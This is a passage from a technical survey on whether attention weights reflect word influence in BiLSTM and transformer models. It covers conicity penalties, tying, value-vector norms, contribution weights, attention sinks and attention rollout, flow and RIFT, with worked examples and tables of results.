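### Pushing the states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues built two encoders with lower conicity. The orthogonal LSTM computes its gates, cell and raw output $\hat{h}_i$ almost as usual, then removes the part of the output that points in the direction of the earlier states:

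$$r_i = \sum_{k<i} h_k, \qquad h_i = \hat{h}_i - \frac{\hat{h}_i \cdot r_i}{r_i \cdot r_i}\, r_i$$

Suppose the raw outputs for three words are (0.6, 0), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4). The first stays as it is. The second loses its component along (0.6, 0) and becomes (0, 0.2). The sum of the first two states is now (0.6, 0.2), and removing that direction from the third output leaves (−0.08, 0.24). Conicity falls from 0.95 to 0.59. The subtraction doesn't touch the cell, so the network can still remember earlier words and use them later. (The example ignores that each corrected state also feeds into the next step.)

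The diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM with an added penalty in training:

$$L = -\log p(y) + \lambda\,\text{conicity}(H)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the similarity of the states. Mohankumar and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for most datasets, 0.2 for CNN and 0.1 for SNLI.

The table compares the ordinary and diversity LSTMs on nine of the datasets. The last two columns give the correlation between attention weights and gradient importance.

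| Task | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, diversity | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, diversity | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.20 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.06 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.08 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.12 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
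| Quora | 0.59 | 0.04 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| bAbI, one statement | 0.56 | 0.07 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| bAbI, two statements | 0.48 | 0.05 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| CNN | 0.45 | 0.06 | 63.1 | 58.2 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Both new encoders worked as intended in tests on the states. When states were erased in order of attention weight, decisions flipped after fewer erasures than in the ordinary LSTM, and shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more. The greater sensitivity to shuffling follows almost directly from the design, since new weights can change nearly all of the context vector.

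The comparison with gradients is better evidence for the prediction about mixing, because it concerns words. The correlation between attention and gradients was higher in the diversity LSTM on 13 of 14 datasets. These are Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves rather than their order, so they can't be compared with the Kendall τ values of Jain and Wallace. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) show how much the two measures can differ, using two made-up explanations for "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both explanations give "great" nearly all the importance but rank the other six words in opposite orders. The Pearson correlation is 0.99 and τ is −0.43. The higher Pearson correlations therefore mainly mean that attention and gradients agree better about the few words with large scores, which are the words a reader of a heatmap looks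 at.

Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate network to select as few words as possible while still letting the classifier predict the label. On SST, the share of attention on the selected words rose from 35% to 62%, even though these words fell from 24% to 18% of the text. On Amazon reviews, the share rose only from 35% to 40%, while the selected words grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so the average attention per selected word fell.

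Attention to punctuation fell to 3.1% on Yelp, 13.8% on Amazon and 3.4% on Quora. The penalty does not specifically target punctuation, so the drop supports the idea that the ordinary models had been using punctuation positions for summaries.

SNLI is the clearest case against the prediction. Conicity fell there from 0.56 to 0.12, below the 0.27 of random vectors, but attention's correlation with gradients also fell, from 0.58 to 0.51, and its correlation with integrated gradients fell from 0.38 to 0.26. The correlations vary so much between texts (standard deviation about 0.35) that a small drop may mean little, but making the states more distinct didn't raise them. People still preferred the diversity LSTM's heatmaps for 62.2% of the SNLI examples, so a heatmap can become more plausible while agreeing less with the gradients.

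Accuracy fell most on CNN, from 63.1% to 58.2% with the penalty and to 54.3% with the orthogonal LSTM. The orthogonal LSTM also lost about five points on Diabetes but gained 16 on the bAbI task with two statements. The two methods evidently remove something useful to the model, at least when the answer depends on a long article.

### From one direction to two

Mohankumar and colleagues' equations describe a forward LSTM, in which $h_i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$, so deleting a word can't change the states before it. In a BiLSTM, deleting a word can change the states on both sides, so training has more mixing between words to undo.

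The penalty needs no adjustment for a BiLSTM, since conicity is defined for any set of vectors. The orthogonal update could run separately in each direction, making each output orthogonal to the sum of that direction's previous outputs. If the concatenated states then had equal norms, their conicity would be exactly $1/\sqrt{T}$, as low as for random vectors. But the gains in agreement between attention and gradients may not carry over, because the concatenated states could be nearly at right angles while each still contained information from the entire text.

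### Distinct states and word-specific states

Suppose a text has two words with input values 1 and 3. The encoder writes their sum into a different entry of each state, so $h_1 = (4,\ 0)$ and $h_2 = (0,\ 4)$. The classifier's vector is $\theta = (1,\ -1)$ and the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of 3.2.

The two states are at right angles, and the score depends heavily on the attention weights. Swapping the weights changes the score to −3.2, and erasing the first state changes it to −4. This model's attention therefore does very well on the shuffling and state-erasure tests, but it doesn't match the influence of the words. With the weights fixed, setting the first word to zero lowers the score by 0.8, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 2.4. The second word has three times the influence of the first, even though it gets 10% of the attention and the first gets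 90%.

The states in this example are distinct but not word-specific. Low conicity requires only that the states point in different directions, and doesn't measure which words they contain. Word-specific states can also fail to be distinct. An encoder that doesn't mix at all will still have high conicity if it adds the same vector to every state, or if the text repeats one word.

Mohankumar and colleagues' results show that distinct states can contain plenty of context. In their simplest bAbI task, a model reads a passage in which Sandra and Daniel go to various places, then answers questions such as "Where is Sandra?" A model without context scored 42.0%, because the word "garden" alone doesn't reveal who went there. The diversity LSTM scored 100%, so it must have connected places with people, although the conicity of its states was only 0.07. Random vectors have a conicity of 0.19, so the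 LSTM's states partly cancel one another. This lowers the penalty but has nothing to do with representing separate words.

Reducing conicity can make states more word-specific, and the better agreement between attention weights and gradients suggests that it often does. Making each state depend mostly on its own word may be an easy way to keep the states apart. The penalty doesn't require this, though, and it may not have happened on SNLI.

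### Keeping each word in its own state

Tutek and Šnajder tried to directly preserve the link between each BiLSTM state and its word. They argue that training with a classification loss doesn't encourage the encoder to preserve that link. The loss depends only on the label, so an encoder could store only "positive" in all 51 states of a review and still classify it correctly. An LSTM also tends to lose information unless its gates stay open.

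They tried four remedies. The two simplest put the embedding back into the state, either by placing it alongside the BiLSTM's output $b_i$ (concatenation) or by adding the two (a residual connection):

$$h_i = [\,b_i\,;\,e_i\,] \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_i = b_i + e_i$$

Tying leaves the encoder as it is but adds a penalty on the squared distance between each state and its embedding, with $\delta$ setting the strength:

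$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i - e_i\rVert^2$$

Masked-word prediction gives the encoder a second task. Training selects 15% of the tokens at random and usually hides them, and the model has to name each selected word from the state at its position. If $\tilde{h}_i$ is that state in the altered text, training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \eta\,L_{\text{mask}}, \qquad L_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}}\log p(w_i \mid \tilde{h}_i)$$

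where $w_i$ is the original word and $\eta$ sets the weight of the extra task. The model scores the candidate words by comparing the state with their embeddings. Tutek and Šnajder froze these embeddings during training, since the model might otherwise find a way to solve the task without retaining information about its input.

To check whether the states had kept their words, they estimated the mutual information between embeddings and states. They chose 1,000 words, collected up to a million occurrences, and sorted the embeddings into 1,000 clusters and the states likewise. With each vector replaced by the number of its cluster, the estimate is

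$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of occurrences whose embedding is in cluster $a$ and whose state is in cluster $b$. The result is 0 if a state's cluster gives no information about the cluster of its word's embedding.

Each cell in the next table gives the mutual information for the most frequent words, then the F1 points lost when the attention weights are shuffled. All models use additive attention. In the column for included embeddings, the mutual information comes from the residual connection and the F1 loss comes from concatenation. These two methods gave similar classification results.

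| Dataset | Ordinary BiLSTM | Embedding included | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.32 / 5.0 | 5.06 / 4.7 | 4.87 / 18.0 | 3.66 / 15.6 |
| AG News | 1.94 / 3.9 | 5.47 / 2.6 | 4.08 / 14.6 | 3.85 / 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.57 / 14.1 | 4.35 / 28.2 | 3.99 / 43.2 | 3.68 / 66.0 |
| IMDB | 2.46 / 13.4 | 5.00 / 14.0 | 5.19 / 43.3 | 3.73 / 26.5 |
| Anemia | 3.71 / 22.4 | 5.25 / 22.2 | 4.24 / 27.6 | 4.02 / 37.7 |

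Every remedy raised the mutual information on every dataset. Including the embedding raised it most on four of the five datasets, but made the predictions much more sensitive to shuffling on only one, 20 Newsgroups.

Tutek (2022), in *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, distinguishes two faults that help to explain this. In "lateral information leakage", content from neighboring positions overpowers a word in its own state. In "vertical information blockage", the gates erase the word from that state. Concatenation prevents blockage because the state includes the word's embedding, but it doesn't prevent leakage. The BiLSTM's part of the vector can still carry information from the whole review, and the classifier can make its prediction without using the embedding.

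Tying works against both faults, since a state that equals its embedding contains its own word and no context. It lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points in these models. It also brought the predictions from single states closer to 0.5, which favors neither class. On AG News, the average prediction with all the attention on one state fell from 0.887 to 0.615. States at neutral words had therefore become more neutral. However, tying doesn't guarantee that a state is word-specific, because a small deviation from the embedding can still contain context, and the classifier can amplify it with large entries in $\theta$.

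The effect of masked-word prediction on mixing is less obvious. A hidden word can be predicted only from its neighbors, so the task trains states to carry context as well as to stay linked to the right word. Its results were also less consistent. With dot-product attention, shuffling lowered the IMDB model's score by 18.5 points after masked-word training and 22.9 without it, although the training was intended to make the drop larger.

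Shuffling shows that the weights on the states matter, and mutual information shows that the states carry information about their words, but neither shows that a word with a large weight has a large influence. Testing that would require comparing attention with leave-one-out or gradient importance in the same models before and after tying. Tutek and Šnajder recommend tying or masked-word training to anyone who wants to interpret attention weights, but they don't claim that either is sufficient.

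### Tests on other models and measures

Adding LSTM layers seems to make a model's output depend less on its attention weights again. In preliminary experiments by Tutek and Šnajder, shuffling those weights in an ordinary IMDB model lowered F1 by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. In tied models, F1 fell by 43.3, 41.1 and 21.3 points, so tying still helped, but less with three layers. Tutek later also tested plain recurrent networks and another gated design with one to three layers. Tying consistently raised mutual information, while masked-word training gave uneven results that varied widely between runs.

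Tutek's thesis also measures how much attention falls on words from a list of about 6,800 positive and negative words. On average across all the designs, tying raised these words' share of attention from about 25% to 38% on SST and from 26% to 46% on IMDB. This makes the heatmaps more plausible, but the measure doesn't test whether they are faithful.

Jukić and colleagues compared the conicity penalty with tying. They trained BiLSTMs and DistilBERT models on four classification datasets and measured how well integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP agreed with one another. The table shows the mean Pearson correlation for the BiLSTM.

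| Dataset | Ordinary | Conicity penalty | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective snippets | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Question types (TREC) | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Tying raised agreement in all eight combinations of model and dataset, measured by either Pearson correlation or τ. The conicity penalty raised agreement the most in some BiLSTMs but lowered it in others, and it made almost no difference to DistilBERT on two of the four datasets. One would expect this if agreement depends on word-specific states, which tying requires and the conicity penalty only sometimes produces.

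The results of Jukić and colleagues suggest that mixing makes input influence harder to measure. If so, part of the disagreement between attention and gradients comes from the gradients. The study did not include attention among the methods it compared, so it doesn't show that attention weights came closer to input influence. Jukić and colleagues also found that the methods agreed least on texts the model had learned easily. They suspect that such texts contain so much evidence for the right class that small changes barely affect the output.

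Chrysostomou and Aletras did test attention at the level of words, with a remedy that leaves the encoder alone. Their method, task-scaling, multiplies each state by a number that depends only on the word at its position:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i}\, h_i$$

The simplest version learns one number for each vocabulary word. It multiplies the word's embedding by that number and adds up the scaled embedding's entries to get $s_{x_i}$. This is meant to give the context vector some information about words that doesn't depend on context.

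They then deleted the top-ranked word of each text and counted how often the decision flipped. Averaged over five encoders and five datasets, with additive attention, deleting the most-attended word flipped 8.4% of decisions in the original models and 7.3% after simple task-scaling, so attention became a slightly worse guide. When words were ranked by the gradient with respect to the attention weights, the flip rate rose from 8.2% to 10.2%. With task-scaling, a state enters the average with the factor $\alpha_i s_{x_i}$. The heatmap shows only $\alpha_i$ and leaves out the word-specific $s_{x_i}$, while the gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes it, which may explain the different results.

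### Constraining the weights instead of the states

An easier remedy is to make the attention weights sparse or to train them toward the words people would choose. If mixing is the cause, neither should be enough, and Meister and colleagues found that sparsity wasn't. Replacing softmax with sparsemax in their BiLSTMs gave fewer words attention weight but hardly changed how evenly the input words influenced a single state. Their measure of this evenness went from 0.71 to 0.72 on IMDB and from 0.93 to 0.91 on SST.

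*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) tests three constraints on the attention of BiLSTM models: a penalty for spreading it widely, training on words that annotators had highlighted, and training on a rule of thumb that favors nouns, verbs and adjectives. All three could make the heatmaps more like the annotators' choices. But with three or five BiLSTM layers instead of one, the resemblance declined under every constraint, and depth mattered more than the choice of constraint. When the penalty was too strong, attention for a pair of sentences about two children on a rug remained only on "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other. The study measures only plausibility, meaning resemblance to the annotators' choices, so it supports the account of mixing only indirectly.

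Outside text, *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) reports that a similar penalty, which concentrates the attention weights, made them reflect more faithfully how agents in a team influence one another, with little or no loss in performance.

Removing the mixing isn't always enough either. Bai and colleagues found attention encoding the label even in a model that averaged fixed word embeddings, which contain no context. They propose training the classifier first with random attention weights, then freezing it and training only the attention layer, so that the classifier can't learn a code based on which words are attended to. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) built artificial datasets of unordered items and knew which items mattered. Attention often reflected the items' importance, but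 some models classified well with misleading attention, and their performance didn't reveal the problem. Haab and colleagues suggest combining the attention of several trained models to reduce the risk of being misled.

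## Attention weight and influence in transformers

In a transformer, attention rather than a recurrent network carries information between words. This happens in every layer, so each layer after the first averages states that earlier layers have already mixed. An attention weight can differ from a word's influence because the weight multiplies a vector whose size and direction also matter, and because, after the first layer, that vector also contains information from other words.

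### One attention layer

A transformer layer starts from one state $h_i$ per position. It multiplies each state by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i$$

To update position $t$, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with every key, turns the results into attention weights with softmax, and averages the values:

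$$\alpha_{ti} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_t = W_O\sum_i \alpha_{ti}\,v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix that maps the average back to the size of a state. This calculation is one attention head. A layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs to the old state. This addition, called the residual connection, gives each token a direct path to the later states at its own position. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

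The BiLSTM classifier had 51 attention weights for the film review. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of positions, so BERT computes 374,544 weights for a text of 51 tokens.

In this design, only attention moves information between positions. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives how a small change in one state affects a head's output at a later position. As in the earlier formula for a classifier without mixing, the attention weight between the two positions multiplies the whole effect, including the part that acts through the key and changes the weights. A head therefore passes on almost nothing from a state that receives almost no attention, unless the other factors are very large.

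Xu and colleagues prove that, across the whole network, a small change in a token can affect the output at a later position only if a chain of nonzero attention weights connects the two. Such a chain nearly always exists because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Xu and colleagues also prove that an input that receives very little attention can still determine the output.

### The size of the value vector

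As in the BiLSTM classifier, a state with a small attention weight can contribute more than one with a large weight if the small weight multiplies a long enough vector.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected for this by measuring the length of the weighted vector:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ti}\, f(h_i)\rVert, \qquad f(h_i) = W_O W_V h_i$$

They applied their version, which also includes a constant term, to BERT with 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The lengths of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22% around a head's mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

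The correction matters most for the separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph. This token gets large attention weights in BERT but contributes little, because its transformed vectors are short where its weights are large. The Spearman correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for this token and −0.06 for ordinary words. (Like Kendall τ, Spearman correlation compares rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, but its values are usually further from zero.) These results support an earlier study's suggestion that a head puts its weight on the separator when there is nothing relevant to gather.

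BERT also reduces the influence of common words through shorter vectors rather than smaller attention weights. Words that were rarer in the training data tended to have longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06). If "the" and "waste" had equal attention weights, "waste" would probably still contribute more.

In a transformer that translates German into English, the corrected scores also matched words with their translations more accurately than attention weights did.

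Different attention weights can also produce the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that such alternatives exist whenever a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. A value vector in BERT has 64 entries, so in a text of 128 tokens any head's weights can vary in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output. These alternatives leave the model's prediction exactly the same, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for weights that kept it within a tolerance.

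Brunner and colleagues also calculated an "effective attention" that removes the part of the weights with no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, the peak at the separator token disappeared. This agrees with Kobayashi et al.'s finding, although the two corrections work differently.

### Contribution weights

The length of a vector doesn't tell whether it adds to the output or cancels part of it. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore include its direction. Their contribution weight is the share of the output that a state supplies in the output's own direction:

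$$c_{ti} = \frac{o_t\cdot \alpha_{ti}f(h_i)}{\lVert o_t\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ti}\times\frac{\lVert f(h_i)\rVert}{\lVert o_t\rVert}\times\cos\big(o_t,\ f(h_i)\big)$$

A state's contribution weight is the product of its attention weight, the size of its transformed value relative to the output, and that value's alignment with the output. Contribution weights sum to one but can be negative. Suppose a head gives attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to three states with transformed values of 3, −1 and 1. The output is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, so the contribution weights are 1.2, −0.4 and 0.2. The first two states have the same attention weight, but their contributions have opposite signs. Correcting for length alone would give the second state a contribution weight of 0.4 instead of −0.4.

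Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In each layer they ranked the tokens by their average score over all later positions, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded the rise in perplexity. They compared four rankings: attention weight alone, attention times length, attention times length divided by the length of the output, and the size of the contribution weight.

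On mathematical word problems, contribution weights gave the best ranking for every model and at every removal rate. Removing the tokens they ranked highest did the most damage, and removing the tokens they ranked lowest did the least. Attention alone gave the worst ranking, and adding direction improved it more than adding length. The four measures came in much the same order on ordinary web text. With one cutoff for all layers instead of a separate one for each, contribution weights were still best in most conditions, but not all.

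Some of this advantage comes from the design of the test. Setting a value vector to zero removes exactly the term $\alpha_{ti}f(h_i)$, and the contribution weight measures that term's share of the layer's output. The test and the contribution weight could still disagree, because the change passes through the rest of the network before it affects perplexity. But the test resembles state erasure more than the removal of a word.

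A contribution weight in layer 20 still describes the state at a position, not the word originally there. If layer 5 copied that word's content into other states, the weight in layer 20 doesn't include those copies. The weight is also a share of only one layer's output, and later layers may not use all of that output.

### Why the first token draws so much attention

In many language models, the first position, which usually holds a marker for the beginning of the text, receives far more attention than its content could justify. Cunningham and Cirone report that in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention, averaged over all layers, heads and positions, but its contribution weight was only 14.2%. In a related model with a billion parameters, the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%.

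One explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its weight somewhere. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes how Qiu and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a gate that lets a head output almost nothing. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. Rizwan and colleagues did not see this effect in their own models, which had only about a million parameters.

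The first token affects the model's output, so leaving it out of the heatmap would be a mistake. When Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank its value vector to zero in LLaMA-3.1-8B, without changing its attention weights, perplexity rose steadily. The vector is short, but it points slightly away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors have an average cosine of about +0.2 with one another. The first token's vector therefore cancels some of what the others have in common.

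Suppose the first token has the value −0.2 and the others average 1. A head that puts 83% of its attention on the first token outputs almost zero (−0.2 × 0.83 + 1 × 0.17 = 0.004). If it put all its attention there, it would output −0.2. Cunningham and Cirone found the same pattern in LLaMA's heads, whose outputs were smallest when the first token had a large share of the attention but not all of it.

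The first token's attention weight thus greatly overstates its contribution, yet the model depends on the token more than that small contribution suggests. In their main removal test, Cunningham and Cirone did not remove the first token or others like it. When they allowed its removal, ranking by attention put it at the top and the models failed immediately. The test would count that failure in favor of attention, even though it doesn't show which words matter.

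### How much of a BERT state comes from its own token

Brunner and colleagues measured how far BERT's states depart from the words at their positions. For each state, they computed its gradient with respect to every input token and divided each gradient's size by the sum of the sizes. They used 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, averaging 58 tokens each.

| After layer | Median share of the state's own token | States with another token as the largest contributor |
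|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If all tokens contributed equally, each would have a share of about 1.7%, so a state in the last layer is still about six times as sensitive to its own token as to an average one, but nearly 90% of its sensitivity is to the rest of the text. Nearby words contributed most of the context, although distant words contributed more in later layers. These shares measure sensitivity rather than saliency, since Brunner et al. did not multiply the gradients by the inputs.

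From the same states, a learned linear map followed by a search for the nearest embedding in the same text recovered 93% of the original tokens at the last layer. The two results are compatible because the search only has to tell one token from a few dozen others, and a small but distinctive part of the vector is enough for that. This weakens a common defense of transformer heatmaps, because a state can remain recognizable as "waste" while most of the information a later layer uses from it concerns the surrounding words.

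### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back through the layers to the input tokens. They average the heads of each layer into a single matrix $W$ of attention weights and account for the residual connection by mixing it equally with the identity matrix $I$:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices, $A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$. This is equivalent to multiplying the weights along each route from an input token to the output position and adding the products. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from an input token to the output position if the network carried nothing else.

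Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens, and position 3 produces the output. In layer 1, position 2 puts 80% of its attention on token 1 and 20% on itself, while the other positions attend only to themselves. In layer 2, position 3 puts 80% of its attention on position 2 and 20% on itself. After the correction for the residual connection, position 2 keeps 60% of its own token in layer 1 and takes 40% from token 1. Position 3 then keeps 60% of its own state in layer 2 and takes 40% from position 2.

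| Token | Attention in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 0.6 |

A heatmap of layer 2 would show no attention to token 1, although its content reaches the output through position 2. Attention rollout and attention flow both give token 1 a nonzero score. Flow gives tokens 1 and 2 the same score, because the smallest capacity on both routes is 0.4.

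Rollout would give the output's exact sensitivity to each input in a model where each new state is half the old state and half the attention average, the values are the states themselves, and the weights never change. Even in that model, a token's contribution would also depend on the value of its input. With the inputs −2, 0.5 and 0.1 from the earlier three-token example, the tokens contribute −0.32, 0.12 and 0.06. The first token has the lowest rollout, but it again determines the output's sign, since removing it changes the output from −0.14 to +0.18.

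Real transformers depart from these assumptions in every layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information on, not of how the states change. Rollout is also the same whichever class the model predicts, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. It can't distinguish evidence for a decision from evidence against it.

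Abnar and Zuidema tested the attention scores on a six-layer transformer that reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown word" symbol and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation between these changes and the attention scores at the position that produces the prediction.

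| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

By the last layer, rollout and flow are far better guides to input influence than the attention weights. But the first layer's weights do almost as well as either. This is what we would expect if context mixing causes the difference, because only the first layer's weights apply to embeddings without context.

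Rollout's low value in layer 1 shows how fragile these correlations are. In that layer, rollout differs from the attention weights only by adding weight to the output position itself, so the rank of that one token accounts for the entire drop from 0.69 to 0.32.

Attention rollout and attention flow also raised the correlation with gradients much less in a pretrained model. In DistilBERT, trained to classify film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.09 for the last layer's attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

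### Decoders and the bias toward early tokens

Language models that generate text are usually decoders, with a causal mask that lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would favor the first tokens in such models. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) measured the strength of this effect.

The researchers used 576 prompts and four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. Most prompts were artificial lookups, which list records such as "river: M" and require the model to give the letter for one key. The rest were questions with one-word answers about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt, the researchers replaced 12 tokens, one at a time, with a similar token and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They did this twice for each token, with different random replacements, and averaged the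 sizes of the two changes.

Their own score, also called RIFT, uses only the best route. It treats each corrected weight as an electrical conductance, adds up the resistances ($1/\text{weight}$) along each route, and takes the inverse of the smallest total. In the two-layer example, token 1 has a resistance of 1/0.4 + 1/0.4 = 5, so its score is 0.20. Tokens 2 and 3 score 0.24 and 0.38.

RIFT's mean Spearman correlation with the effect of replacing a token was between 0.52 and 0.68 on nine sets of prompts. These effects are noisy, since the effects of two random replacements of the same tokens correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation with the effect of a single replacement, which is the fairer comparison with those figures, was 0.48 to 0.63. The correlations for rollout, flow and the token's distance from the answer were all 0.37 or lower.

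Attention flow hardly depended on the text. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, it ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. Attention rollout also followed token position strongly.

Jin and colleagues explain the bias by counting routes. Under a causal mask, a route can only stay where it is or move toward the end of the text. With $L$ layers, the number of routes from position $s$ to position $t$ is

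$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

With three layers, a token has one route to its own position, three to the next position and six to the one after that. With 28 layers, the token just before the answer has 28 routes to it, and a token 100 positions back has about $3\times10^{27}$. If all the connections were equally strong, rollout would grow in proportion to the number of routes and flow in proportion to the distance, while RIFT would be the same for every token.

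Attention flow can rank tokens by position even when attention weights are unequal, as they are in real models. In the last layer, flow from token $s$ can enter the answer position only from positions $s$ to $t$. It therefore can't exceed the last layer's total weight on those positions, and that total shrinks as $s$ moves to the right. If the earlier layers have enough capacity, flow equals this limit, so earlier tokens rank higher whatever the individual weights are. Jin and colleagues found that flow exactly equalled the limit in one of the Qwen3 models.

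Both arguments depend on the causal mask. In an encoder without a mask, a route can visit any of the $T$ positions after each layer except the last, so every token has $T^{L-1}$ routes to the output position. With equal weights, rollout would give every token the same score. The limit on flow would also be the same for every token, since every position can send flow to the output position. The results for Qwen3 and Llama therefore don't contradict Abnar and Zuidema's, which come from a transformer without a mask. Abnar and Zuidema also advised correcting for the number of visible positions before using their methods on a decoder, but Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected versions.

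### Which attention weights are useful in decoders

Jin and colleagues also ranked tokens by a much simpler score, the largest attention weight each token received from the answer position in any layer, after averaging the heads. This score trailed RIFT by only 0.03 to 0.20 and beat rollout on all nine sets of prompts.

This is probably because these tasks require little mixing. For the token that holds the answer, the best route was a single jump in 94–100% of prompts. The route stayed at the token's own position through most of the layers, often until about layer 20 of 28, and then moved straight to the answer position. In that case, an attention weight would be a good guide to a word's influence, because the state it applies to would still mainly represent that word. However, Jin and colleagues have not confirmed the jump by intervening on that layer.

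Much of RIFT's success also comes from picking out the relevant record. On the artificial tasks, a score that only marked that record's tokens would have a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70 with the effects. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33.

When a model reasons at length before it answers, the best single path may miss more of an input's influence. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about images, where the decisive evidence is an officer's cap. Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by its direct contribution to the answer, 51st by its best path, and second by the sum of all its paths, including those through words the model had generated, such as "badge". These paths run from token to token rather than from layer to layer, and their connections account for the direction of the value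 vectors, so the example doesn't support ordinary rollout. But it suggests that the best way to combine paths depends on the task.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared attention with gradients by replacing the embeddings of chosen tokens with zeros in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This method has the usual flaws of removal tests, but it uses neither attention nor gradients as the standard. Each score, where higher is better, is the probability of the correct next token when only the top-ranked tokens remain, minus its probability when those tokens are removed, summarized over different numbers of top-ranked tokens.

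| Ranking | Completing facts | Questions about passages | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Mean attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Mean attention beat both gradient methods on all three tasks, though only barely for integrated gradients on film reviews. Rollout, which was meant to improve on attention weights, did much worse than mean attention and was worse than random on one task. The researchers' own method produced the best ranking. It carries the target word's vector backward through the network and uses the values, queries and keys as well as the attention weights.

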